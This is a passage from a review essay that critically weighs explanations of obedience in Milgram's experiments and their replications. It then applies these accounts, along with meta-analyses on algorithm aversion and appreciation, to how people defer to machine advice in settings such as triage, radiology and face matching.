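Alexander Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney tried to avoid this problem in an online study published in 2014 by giving different prods to different people. Participants saw pictures of 30 groups and had to choose a negative adjective for each. The series began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with groups that most people like, so the task became more unpleasant as it went on. The prod that gave an order was again the least effective of the four, and this time its place in the sequence of prods could not be the reason.

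Grzyb and Dolinski say that this study has nothing to do with Milgram's situation, because participants faced no moral dilemma, hurt nobody and had no authority figure pressing them. The claim that there was no moral dilemma goes too far, because people evidently disliked the task. When Birney's group later asked 28 people about a version of it, their average rating of how toxic it was rose from 2.4 out of 7 for the Klan to 5.4 for a family walking in a park, and their willingness to do it fell from 5.4 to 1.6. But insulting a photograph is much milder than shocking a man who is screaming, and leaving a website takes no courage. The study shows that an order can make people less willing to persist with a distasteful task, but not that it would have the same effect in Milgram's laboratory.

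Grzyb and Dolinski argue that a polite request from an authority can work as a command, so the success of the first three prods is not evidence against the agentic state. They say the fourth prod failed because the Experimenter was now telling participants they had no choice, which broke the promise made at the start that they could withdraw at any time.

The promise is hard to find in Milgram's procedure. His 1963 report mentions only that participants could keep the money whatever happened, not that they were free to stop. Burger repeatedly told his participants that they could withdraw, as did Grzyb and Dolinski, so the explanation fits the modern replications better than the original. Even without a promise, though, "You have no other choice" was obviously false, and people often react to such a statement by proving it wrong. Haslam et al.'s *Shock Treatment* accepts that the denial of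 free will was part of what provoked resistance. The fourth prod therefore combines an order with a denial of choice, and it may have failed because of the denial.

Other evidence suggests that orders can work. In the analysis by Nick Haslam and colleagues, explicit direction was associated with higher obedience. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) told people to shred live bugs in a coffee grinder altered so that no bugs were harmed. They presented the instruction to some participants as a demand and reminded others that they were free to choose. Neuroscience News' *Moral Conundrums* reports that obedience can rise when the act is presented as a demand. The prods support a narrower conclusion than Reicher and Haslam's: people who have already objected several times do not give in when told they have no choice.

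### Milgram's experiment with actors

For *Shock Treatment*, Alexander Haslam, Reicher and the film-maker Kathryn Millard rebuilt Milgram's laboratory and ran the experiment with 14 professional actors as Teachers, allowing shocks up to the full 450 volts. Millard first helped each actor develop a fictional character, drawing partly on the actor's own life. The actors knew that their characters had volunteered for a psychology experiment, but not what it would involve. They were meant to respond as their characters would, and to leave any distress behind with the character afterwards.

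Seven actors took part in the new baseline. The other seven were split among four other conditions: a silent Learner, two fellow Teachers who refuse, an absent Experimenter, and a Learner in the same room. All 14 continued to at least 195 volts. Their average maximum was 301 volts, compared with about 345 in the matching versions of Milgram's study. Actors also tended to go further in the conditions where Milgram's participants had gone further, with a correlation of .59.

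Ten of the actors heard the fourth prod, and nine of them stopped immediately. This result has the same weakness as Milgram's, because the Experimenter again used the prods in order. Before he told one participant, Lana, that she had no choice, she had already said that he might have to find somebody else.

Afterwards the actors rated, from 0 to 10, how much they had identified with the Experimenter and his scientific goals, and with the Learner as a member of the general community. The gap between the two ratings predicted the maximum shock they gave (r = .56, p = .04). Haslam and colleagues take this as direct support for engaged followership. But identification with the Learner alone predicted the maximum shock just as well (r = −.59, p = .03), and identification with the Experimenter did not predict it reliably (r = .36, p = .21).

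These figures do not establish the theory's distinctive claim that people go on because they support the authority's cause. They fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that people stop when they feel for the person they are hurting, whatever they think of the science. With only 14 participants, a real effect of identifying with the Experimenter could easily have gone undetected. Participants also gave their ratings afterwards, when those who had just walked out in protest had reason to feel close to the Learner.

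### Belief in science

If people obey for the sake of a cause, it should matter how much they value it. Milgram's archive at Yale contains some evidence. After all the experiments had ended, he sent participants a questionnaire and a five-page report that revealed the deception, and many replied with comments. Reicher and Haslam, with two colleagues, coded these comments for how engaged the writers were with the science. The more engaged participants supported the research more and felt less distress about it afterwards, though they had been no less stressed during the experiment.

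The participants had just read in Milgram's report that obedience to authority might be "the crucial issue of our time". The replies therefore show that people who valued the research found it easier to accept what they had done, but not that they had done it for the research. In their summary of the findings, Reicher and Haslam do not say whether the more engaged participants had given stronger shocks.

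*Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in an experiment that used the same kind of adjective task as the 2014 study. The researchers told participants that the task would advance either neuroscience, which people tend to regard as a "hard" science, or social science, which they regard as "soft". If people persist for the sake of science, they should persist longer for a field that seems more scientific.

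In the first study, of 198 postgraduates, the neuroscience group labelled an average of 22.8 of the 30 pictures before stopping, compared with 18.1 in the social science group, a moderate difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The second study recruited 520 people online, but many of their comments suggested that they had not understood the task, so Birney and colleagues kept the 396 who clearly had. Among these, the neuroscience group averaged 27.5 and the social science group 25.8, a difference that only just reached significance (p = .043) and disappeared when everyone was included.

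The third study, with 382 fluent English speakers, found no difference (p = .555). Birney and colleagues suggest that the timing was responsible. They collected the data in December 2020, when governments were relying on behavioural science to slow the spread of COVID-19, and participants rated the two fields as equally important. They had foreseen this and added the importance question beforehand, which makes the explanation more credible than one invented afterwards. But they had not asked it in the first two studies, so nobody knows whether those participants thought neuroscience more important. Participants in the third study also still considered neuroscience the harder science, by about as wide a margin as in the first.

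Birney and colleagues reasoned that if the pandemic was to blame, people who saw the study as more scientific should still go further. Their fourth study asked 306 people for their impressions after the task, without mentioning either field. The correlation between how scientific they found the study and how many pictures they labelled was .01. Birney and colleagues instead stress indirect links. People who found the study more scientific also trusted the researchers more, disliked the task less and felt happier about taking part, and each of these was associated with labelling more pictures. But people who have just finished an unpleasant task may convince themselves that it was worthwhile, so finishing could have caused the favourable impressions. Of the four studies, one clearly supported the theory, one supported it or not depending on which participants are counted, one failed to support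 it, and the last found almost no correlation where the theory needed a positive one.

Research with an apparent victim gave better support. In *Sacrificing Animals in the Name of Scientific Authority*, participants had to give a fish half a metre long as many as 12 doses of a toxic chemical, supposedly for research on animal learning. The fish was a robot. In two experiments, with about 150 people each, participants harmed it more if the researchers had first put them in a pro-science frame of mind. This partly answers the complaint that the online studies lacked a victim, although the fish, unlike Milgram's learner, couldn't ask to be released.

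In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) report evidence against the importance of science. They used the shortened procedure that stops at 150 volts, and described the study to some participants as scientific research and to others as marketing. They also varied whether it took place at a university. Neither change significantly affected obedience.

In their later critique, Grzyb and Dolinski say that obedience was "just as high" with the marketing story. Finding no significant difference doesn't quite prove that. The shortened procedure also means a cause can raise obedience only a little, because most people reach the last switch anyway, as they did in Grzyb and Dolinski's experiment on teaching. Supporters of engaged followership could add that people can identify with a company too. But if any cover story counts as a cause, the theory no longer predicts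 which ones will produce obedience.

Obedience was lower when Milgram ran the experiment in a Bridgeport office, and when an apparent fellow volunteer was in charge. Birney and colleagues cite both results as evidence that scientific prestige mattered. But chance or a change of actors could explain the first drop, and a lack of explicit direction could explain the second.

### Measuring identification with the person giving orders

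The most demanding recent test is Le and Caspar's (2026) *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, which measured identification in people who gave real shocks. Le and Caspar recruited 70 people in Ghent, in pairs of strangers. As in Caspar's earlier research, the two took turns as agent and victim, and nobody was deceived about the shocks. On each of 96 trials, the agent heard a recorded instruction from the experimenter through headphones. On 64 trials the experimenter told the agent to give a mildly painful shock, and on the other 32 not to. The agent then pressed a key to shock or spare the victim while watching the victim's hand on a screen.

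Each participant later answered 14 questions about identification with the experimenter, such as whether they felt strong ties with her. Le and Caspar split the participants at the middle score into low and high groups. Both groups refused equally often when ordered to give shocks. The data were about five times as likely if identification made no difference as if it did. Le and Caspar list several earlier studies with real shocks that also found no link between identification and obedience, and one in which a link disappeared after accounting for other characteristics.

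The study also bears on the dispute over responsibility. On Milgram's account, people who identify with an authority might pass responsibility to it more easily, whereas on Reicher and Haslam's account they should adopt its goals and feel more responsible for the result. But the groups felt equally responsible. Participants who felt more responsible did refuse more often in one analysis, as Milgram's theory predicts, but the simple correlation between felt responsibility and refusal was not significant after Le and Caspar corrected for multiple tests.

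Reicher and Haslam have a reasonable answer to this study. Le and Caspar did not assign people to identify more or less with the experimenter, and even the low-identification group averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale, so few participants felt distant from her. More importantly, the questions were about the experimenter as a person. Engaged followership is mainly about identifying with the experimenter's cause, and someone can believe in a research project without feeling close to the person running it.

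Grzyb and Dolinski criticize Reicher and Haslam for treating identification with science and identification with the Experimenter as one thing. In Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment on teaching, having taught the Learner might have made participants feel more committed to the research and so obey more, or feel closer to the Learner and so obey less. The theory fits either result because it doesn't predict how strongly a person will identify with each side.

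Milgram's account has the same weakness, but researchers could at least ask participants about identification, in principle before the shocks begin. Until they do so in a realistic experiment, there is better evidence that concern for the victim reduces obedience than that devotion to a cause increases it. Commitment to science probably influenced some of Milgram's participants. About a quarter of the 46 obedient participants in the recorded interviews said without prompting that the experiment was important, though others gave different reasons, including trust that the Learner was safe.

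### What engaged followership predicts about machines

Engaged followership implies that people will follow a machine's advice more readily when it seems to be working with them toward a goal they care about. Doctors should agree more often with a radiology system that displays "Checking this area could help us catch cancers earlier" than with one that displays "You must check this area". The difference should be greatest among doctors who have already rejected the advice once, because an order would then turn a disagreement into a power struggle.

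If the identification account is right, people's deference to a system should depend on its purpose as well as its accuracy. Nurses should defer more to a triage system if they believe the hospital bought it to treat patients sooner than if they believe it bought the same software to save money. In Milgram's theory, the hospital's official adoption of the system would be enough for nurses to defer in both cases.

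The two accounts also differ on personal responsibility. In Milgram's theory, having to sign for each decision should reduce deference. An engaged follower already regards the decision as their own and may be proud of it, so signing should make little difference. By this reasoning, a police officer who saw the casino's face-matching system as part of a common effort against trespassers would have arrested Killinger even if he expected to be held personally responsible.

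If the identification account is right, people will also follow a machine less when they identify with those its advice would harm. An official who has lived on benefits, for example, would be quicker to question software that flags a claimant for fraud. She would catch more of the false flags, but she might also reject more of the correct ones, because identifying with a claimant doesn't tell her whether the software is right.

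## Other explanations: trust, awkwardness and rules that broke down

Many of Milgram's participants said they had not thought they were hurting anyone, whereas Milgram and his critics Reicher and Haslam all set out to explain why people would knowingly hurt a stranger. After the sessions, the actor who played the Experimenter interviewed participants and often asked them why they had gone on or stopped. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to recordings of 117 of these interviews, from five versions of the experiment. In 91 of them, the participant gave at least one explanation.

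### Trust that the Learner was safe

Forty-six of those 91 participants had continued to 450 volts. Turowetz and Hollander report in *Explaining Milgram* that 33 of the 46 (72%) said at least once that the Learner was not really being harmed. Fewer cited their instructions (27) or the importance of the experiment (11). Only six of the 91 participants used the word "science" or "scientific", according to Jarrett (2017) in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*.

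Most of these explanations relied on the Experimenter. "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me," one man told him. Another had assumed somebody had let the Learner out. Turowetz and Hollander call this "doing being ordinary". Participants arrived expecting a normal psychology study, run by someone who would step in if anything went wrong. When the Learner screamed and the Experimenter carried on, those expectations no longer fitted what they heard, and many resolved the conflict by looking for evidence that the Learner was safe.

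Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, accept these findings but argue that they are compatible with engaged followership. They point out that the interviews put participants on the defensive. Someone who has to justify hurting a man is more likely to say that the man was all right than to praise the research. They also argue that trusting the Experimenter is a sign of shared identity, because people trust those they see as on their side.

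Their point about defensiveness is fair, but it only weakens the evidence and doesn't make it support their theory. Some participants may have decided only afterwards that the Learner had been safe, so the 72% may overstate how many thought so at the time. The questionnaires that Reicher and Haslam rely on are probably biased in the opposite direction, because participants had already read Milgram's report.

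The argument about trust is weaker. Airline passengers trust the pilot to land safely without sharing the airline's goals. Turowetz and Hollander say that the participants who cited trust treated the Experimenter as competent but showed no sign of approving of his study or identifying with its aims. If all trust counts as identification, no interview in which people say they trusted the Experimenter could be evidence against engaged followership. In their formal reply, *Multiple compliant processes*, Hollander and Turowetz (2018) conclude that the evidence supports several explanations of obedience, and that engaged followership is only one of them.

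### Whether participants believed in the shocks

Some participants may have trusted the Experimenter and thought the shocks hurt but did no damage. Others suspected that there were no shocks at all. Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata wrote an analysis of these suspicions, which Gina Perry, a historian of science, found unpublished in Milgram's archive. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, which Perry wrote with three colleagues, re-analysed the data. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts.

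The data came from 656 questionnaires in which participants reported how far they had believed the Learner was receiving painful shocks. Those who believed it were two and a half times as likely to defy the Experimenter, Perry told Dolan (2019) in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*. Perry concludes that people refused largely to spare the Learner pain, and that scepticism raised the apparent rate of obedience.

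However, participants filled in the questionnaires after the experiment, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a strong reason to say they had never been fooled. Perry and colleagues themselves doubt how reliable Milgram's questionnaire data are. Citing Doris, Niemi and Machery's *True believers* (2024), Künstler objects in *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects* (2024) that disbelief does not explain why people kept going, since someone who had seen through the experiment could just as well have walked out. Those who saw through it may have had no reason to spoil a harmless study, but that would not explain why so many participants sweated and trembled.

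Later experiments suggest that disbelief is not necessary for obedience. When Grzyb and Dolinski questioned their 80 Polish participants afterwards, none doubted that the shocks had been real, yet most had obeyed up to 150 volts. The sessions ended there, so nobody knows how many would have gone on to 450. Disbelief may well have raised Milgram's obedience rates, but nobody can tell by how much from answers participants gave after they knew what they had done.

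### The awkwardness of refusing

A participant who wanted to stop had to tell the Experimenter face to face, even if he believed the Learner was suffering. Milgram noticed that people dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude", and he counted this among the binding factors that kept them from quitting. In a 2024 review of explanations for Milgram's results, Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler argue that fear of this confrontation explains why many participants continued to the end.

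The most striking evidence comes from comparing Milgram's conditions. An average of 11.25% of participants completed the series where they could stop without clashing directly with the Experimenter, compared with 54.61% where stopping required a clash. Künstler calculated these averages from Milgram's results in another article, *Stanley Milgram's Purloined Letter* (2024). Grzyb and Dolinski quote them but do not list the conditions that went into each.

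The choice of conditions matters because Milgram's versions differed in several ways at once. Participants who received their orders by telephone could avoid a face-to-face clash, but the Experimenter also couldn't see which switch they pressed. Teachers who chose the shock level themselves had nobody to defy, but they also had no orders to continue. The gap between the two averages may therefore reflect weaker supervision or the lack of orders, as well as less awkwardness.

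The confrontation account is a poor fit for the condition in which participants heard only recorded instructions, because more than a third of them still went to 450 volts. The experimenter was not in the room to be offended, though some participants may have expected to face him when he came back.

The participants who lied over the telephone about the shocks they were giving are better evidence, because they were willing to disobey the Experimenter but not to admit it. Awkwardness is the natural explanation, since we would not expect this behaviour from people who had surrendered responsibility or were devoted to the research.

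Grzyb and Dolinski combine awkwardness with concern for the Learner. On their view, participants have to choose between hurting the Learner and disappointing the Experimenter, and find both unpleasant. Hurting the Learner is more unpleasant for participants who have taught him, which could explain why they needed more prods. But unless someone measures the two kinds of discomfort separately, this account has the same weakness as Milgram's balance of strain and binding factors.

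Künstler argues that refusing was also hard because participants, by accepting the instructions at the start, had committed themselves to giving a shock after every wrong answer. Only the Experimenter could release them, and with each prod he told them that he would not. Künstler therefore thinks they were applying rules they had accepted rather than obeying orders. He describes this as a research programme that still needs work, not yet a theory. But it can be tested, because it implies that people who feel bound by the rules of an experiment should follow them.

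### How the memory test fell apart

The people who went to 450 volts did not follow the rules of the memory test. In *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence* (*Political Psychology*, 2026), David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 session recordings from four conditions close to Milgram's standard version. They checked whether participants had carried out the test as instructed, as earlier researchers had largely assumed.

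Each shock was part of a sequence of five steps. The Teacher had to:

1. read out a word and four possible partners;
2. tell the Learner whether his answer was right or wrong;
3. announce the voltage;
4. press the switch;
5. read out the correct answer, so that the Learner could learn from his mistake.

Participants knew what to do. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that they practised with ten word pairs, seven of which the Learner got wrong, while the Experimenter corrected the participants' mistakes. He told them it was "very important that you follow this procedure exactly", and the printed instructions stayed on the desk.

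Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a participant left out a step or carried it out in a way that defeated its purpose. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that no fully obedient participant completed every sequence correctly. These participants always pressed the switch, but on average they broke the procedure in 48.4% of their sequences. Participants who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of their sequences before they quit, and seven of them made no mistakes.

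Timing may explain part of this difference. Violations were rare at first, rose sharply once the Learner began to protest, and stayed high after he fell silent. Obedient participants went through all of these later sequences, while those who quit missed many of them. Someone who stops after ten shocks also has fewer chances to make a mistake than someone who gives 30.

The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question while the Learner was still shouting. He could hardly hear it, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock. Obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences in which he protested, compared with 9.4% for those who later refused. Robbins reports that the obedient group did it more at every point where the Learner protested, so the stage of the experiment does not explain the difference.

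These results are a problem for engaged followership. Someone who hurts a stranger for the sake of memory research should care whether the memory test works, and a question the Learner can't hear makes the test useless. The participants who eventually refused had done more to protect the research than those who finished. Supporters could reply that even committed people make mistakes under stress, which would fit the rise in violations when the protests began. But obedient participants kept skipping steps after the protests had stopped.

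The results are also a problem for Milgram's theory, since a person who has become the instrument of an authority should carry out all of its instructions. Robbins goes too far in concluding that the obedient participants were not in an agentic state, because Milgram thought that people in this state pay close attention to what the authority wants and very little to the victim. The Experimenter rarely objected when participants skipped a step, but he did when they stopped giving shocks. A Teacher who watched him closely could reasonably have concluded that only the shocks mattered. Talking over the Learner could have been another way of relieving strain. The findings are stronger evidence against Künstler's account, because his list of the rules that participants had accepted includes announcing the voltage and giving the correct answer.

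Kaposi and Sumeghy propose that the Experimenter's silence was a form of coercion. As the memory test fell apart, the shocks lost the purpose that had justified them, but the Experimenter still expected participants to give them. They compare this to coercive control, a term from research on domestic violence for domination that needs no explicit threats. An abuser can isolate someone, regulate small details of their behaviour, and treat worsening conditions as normal.

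Kaposi had earlier studied everything the Experimenter did in 140 recorded sessions. In The Open University's *'Please continue'*, he reports that the Experimenter made almost no attempt to inspire or bully participants. When he argued with them, they tended to leave. He mostly relied on "Please continue", which almost always worked. One woman gave a 405-volt shock, heard nothing from the Learner, and asked whether he was all right. The Experimenter said "Please continue," and she went on to 420 volts. Kaposi sees this polite phrase as a way of dismissing every concern a participant raised.

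The lack of inspiring leadership counts against engaged followership, though the Experimenter may not have needed to inspire people who already believed in science. It is less clear that he coerced them. He said "Please continue" to people who later walked out as well as to those who finished. If silence and a polite request are both coercive, it is hard to think of anything an Experimenter could have done that was not. A better test would compare an Experimenter who ignores skipped steps with one who stops the session and corrects them. If his silence was coercive, fewer people should finish when he makes them follow the procedure properly.

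The recordings cannot show why participants broke the rules. They may have been anxious or forgetful, or they may have deliberately talked over the Learner to avoid hearing him. Skipping steps may have made it easier to continue, or people who had already decided to continue may have been hurrying to finish. Obedient participants failed to announce the voltage more often than those who refused, which suggests they were avoiding a reminder of how strong the shocks had become. But people in a hurry would also skip a step that nobody enforced.

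### What these explanations predict about machines

If trust explains deference, people will follow a machine when they assume that someone competent has tested it and would step in if it went wrong. A nurse who doubts a triage system's advice may accept it because she thinks the hospital would have withdrawn an unsafe system, or because a doctor will see the patient later. She would then question the same advice more often after learning that nobody monitors the system and no doctor will check the decision. Making her responsible for the decision would have less effect if she still believed that the patient was safe.

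If awkwardness explains deference, refusing a machine should be much easier than refusing a person. Someone can click "reject" on a triage system's recommendation without being rude to it or disappointing it. People should defer more when overruling the machine means telling a colleague that they disagree, or when the machine has a voice and a face that make refusal feel impolite. Experiments with robots in the Experimenter's place are relevant here. Awkwardness should also leave private judgement intact, so people who follow wrong advice in front of others should often be able to recognise it as wrong in an anonymous questionnaire. In Reno, on this account, Jager would have found it easier to reject the match alone at a screen than in front of the casino's security staff, with Killinger already in handcuffs.

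Kaposi and Sumeghy's findings suggest that people may keep accepting a machine's advice after they stop doing the checks that were supposed to justify accepting it. A radiologist might at first examine each scan before looking at the software's result, then start skipping this step on busy days. If nothing happens when she skips it, she may conclude that the hospital only cares whether she gets through the scans. Robbins sees the same danger in chatbots, most of which give equally polished answers to people who check every source and people who copy the text without reading it. If this explanation is right, people should defer less to wrong advice when the system warns them, or a supervisor objects, after they skip a check.

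## The advice-weighing account: trusting the source expected to be more accurate

A radiologist who stops checking her software's results may think it reads scans better than she does. According to the advice-weighing account, most deference is a judgement of this kind and doesn't require the adviser to have authority over the person. People compare how accurate they expect the adviser and themselves to be, consider the effort of working out the answer alone, and lean towards whichever option looks better.

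This account only partly fits Milgram's experiments, because the Teacher mainly faced a moral question. Machine advice more often concerns questions of fact, where accuracy matters most.

The account also predicts that a nurse will follow the hospital's official triage system and the same software on a colleague's phone equally often if she thinks they are equally accurate. Learning how often the system is wrong should make a large difference to how often she follows it, while learning that the hospital bought it to save money should matter only if that makes her doubt its quality.

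### How much weight advice deserves

Unlike its rivals, this account comes with a standard for how much people ought to defer. Suppose a person and a machine estimate the same number. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their mistakes are unrelated. Let *p* be the person's typical error and *m* the machine's, so that the squares *p*² and *m*² are their error variances (average squared errors). If the person gives weight *w* to the advice and 1 − *w* to their own guess, the final answer has an average squared error of

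(1 − *w*)²*p*² + *w*²*m*²

A low weight keeps most of the person's own error, and a high weight brings in most of the machine's. The total is smallest where a small change in *w* no longer reduces it, which is where (1 − *w*)*p*² equals *wm*². Solving for *w* gives

best weight on advice = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

Suppose a person guessing the number of coins in a jar is typically off by 20, and a machine advising them is typically off by 10. The error variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the machine's estimate is 400/500, or 0.8. If the person first guesses 60 and the machine's estimate is 100, the best final answer is 92.

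At a weight of 0.8, the person's typical error falls to about 9 coins, slightly less than the machine's own. A weight of 0.5, which moves the person only halfway to the machine's estimate, leaves a typical error of about 11 coins. That is under-reliance in this example, because the person would do better to copy the machine outright.

The best weight changes if the assumptions fail. If the machine also guessed 10 coins too high on average, the square of that bias would count as part of its error, and the best weight would fall to 0.67. If the person and the machine tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight would rise to 1, because the person's guess would add nothing useful. The formula gives a weight for advice in general, so someone with a good reason to doubt a particular estimate should give it less weight, though people often fail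 to spot wrong advice.

The formula suggests one explanation for the arrest in Reno, where the software reported a 100% match. An adviser that never errs has an error variance of zero and gets a weight of 1, however good the other evidence is. If Jager took the figure to mean that the software could not be wrong, nothing Killinger showed him could have counted for much. But a match score usually measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

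### The cost of checking

Accepting advice takes almost no effort, while checking it takes time. A check is worth making when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

Suppose a triage system is wrong once in 50 cases, and a nurse can catch half of its errors by checking each case for three minutes. If a missed error creates an hour of extra work, each check saves only 0.6 minutes on average, so it isn't worth making. If a missed error creates ten hours of work, each check saves six minutes and is worth making. Someone who skips checks may therefore be using their time sensibly, without having surrendered responsibility to anyone.

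However, the answer depends on whose time and trouble they count. A closer look at Killinger's documents would have taken Jager a few minutes, but Killinger spent half a day in detention. A person who considers only their own time and trouble will check too little, even if they know exactly how accurate the machine is.

People may also misjudge how much effort a machine saves them. Poirier (2025) pooled 125 studies of software that recommends products to consumers and found that people tend to underestimate the effort they put into a decision when they have such help. If the same is true at work, some people rely on a system partly because they think it saves them more effort than it does.

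### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

If people weigh advice by its accuracy, seeing a machine outperform a person should lead them to choose the machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that it often did not. Their participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or to a human's, either their own or someone else's. One task was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Before choosing, participants saw how well the algorithm had done, how well the human had done, both, or neither.

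In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Researchers now use the term "algorithm aversion" more broadly, for giving a machine's advice less weight than the same or worse advice from a person.

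In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied how people respond to advice before they have seen the adviser make any mistakes. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was one pound too low. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

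The label also mattered when people predicted how high songs would rank in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how attracted one stranger would be to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues called this tendency to give advice more weight when it is said to come from a machine "algorithm appreciation". They then asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to favour the human advice, which suggests that many of them assumed people distrust algorithms.

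The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants who had seen no past performance either preferred the algorithm or had no clear preference, and Logg's participants never learned how accurate the advice was. People seem to begin with high expectations of algorithms and lower them when they see one fail.

Overconfidence may also explain part of the apparent aversion. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task without any information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to have their pay depend on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they rated their own judgement above another participant's.

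The advice-weighing account is consistent with people trusting a source less after it makes a mistake, especially if they had expected it to be nearly perfect, but not with their choosing a human forecaster who has just done worse than a machine. Many participants in the 2015 experiments made that choice after seeing both records. They may have thought that a person would learn from a mistake and a machine would repeat it, but the records were better evidence than that general belief.

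People can show algorithm appreciation and still rely on algorithms too little. In an experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues told some that their advice came from one person, picked at random from 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. One person's guess should be about as good as the participant's own, so it should get a weight of 0.5. Averaging 314 independent guesses cancels out most of the error, so by the formula the algorithm should have got a weight of almost 1. Participants gave the single person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, which suggests they recognised that the algorithm was better but greatly underestimated how much better.

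Experts were further from the benchmark. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four questions, two of them about world politics. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. An expert who makes smaller errors than other people should give advice less weight, but these experts discounted it too much. Among participants who received advice from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

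It is also unclear how long aversion lasts after an error. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked 87 people to forecast a river's water level over ten rounds, as if they managed flood protection for a city. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw the adviser's, revised their own and learned the true level. Everyone received the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from a human expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, when following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but was good in every later round.

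Participants did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and in later rounds they increased their use of the algorithm faster. The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference immediately after the error. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have persuaded them that the first mistake was exceptional. If so, information about accuracy affected their use of advice as the advice-weighing account predicts.

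The account less easily explains why a little control makes people so much more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A small adjustment can barely change the forecast's accuracy. People may value having a say in the result, or may want to be able to correct an obvious mistake.

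### What the pooled experiments show

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that perceived accuracy matters. It combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people who had made an estimate, received advice and made another estimate. The average weight of advice was 0.39. When Bailey and colleagues analysed the likely influences together, only information suggesting how good the adviser was, such as a description of them as an expert or a novice, had an independent effect. Participants' age, gender and cultural individualism did not predict the weight they gave to advice.

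The average weight was 0.48 for advisers who seemed good, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.32 for those who seemed poor. These differences are in the direction the account predicts, but they are small. The formula gives a weight of 0.8 to an adviser whose typical error is half one's own, and 0.2 to one whose error is twice one's own. The descriptions in these experiments seldom allow such an exact comparison, but people seem to give almost every adviser a middling weight and adjust it only a little.

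Bailey and colleagues also suggest that people weigh advice by how accurate it seems, not how accurate it is. That goes beyond their evidence, because they could determine actual accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of the combined analysis. They found that people gave more weight to neutrally described advisers on uncertain or subjective questions (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). This also fits the account, since people who are unsure of their own answer have more to gain from someone else's.

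Bailey's analysis covers advice in general and does not compare machines with people. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*), using 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans and the situation does not call for personal treatment. When both conditions held, participants favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

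The need for capability is what the advice-weighing account would predict. The need for personal treatment is harder to interpret. Patients may avoid a diagnostic system because they fear that it will overlook what is unusual about them, which is a worry about accuracy. They may also want to hear bad news from another person, even if the machine is more often right. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the combinations after removing eight outliers:

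| How the situation looked to the coders | Preference for AI (*d*) |
|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 |

Participants preferred more capable AI to humans only when personal treatment seemed unnecessary. When it seemed necessary, they preferred humans by about the same amount whether or not the AI was more capable. An account based on accuracy alone would not predict this unless people consider personal attention part of getting the answer right.

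As MIT Sloan explains, a group of coders, not the participants, rated capability and personal treatment, so the results are evidence more about types of situation than about what each participant believed. The results also vary widely. Even in the most favourable situations, Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of effects would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some groups would still prefer humans. Many of the studies measured opinions of automated job interviews, computer-written news or restaurant robots, and did not test whether anyone followed advice. The latest date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

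Other meta-analyses also find an overall preference for humans. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found an average effect of −0.21. Reactions were most negative to AI with a physical body, such as robots, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The robots in the two analyses must therefore differ in some way, perhaps in the jobs they do.

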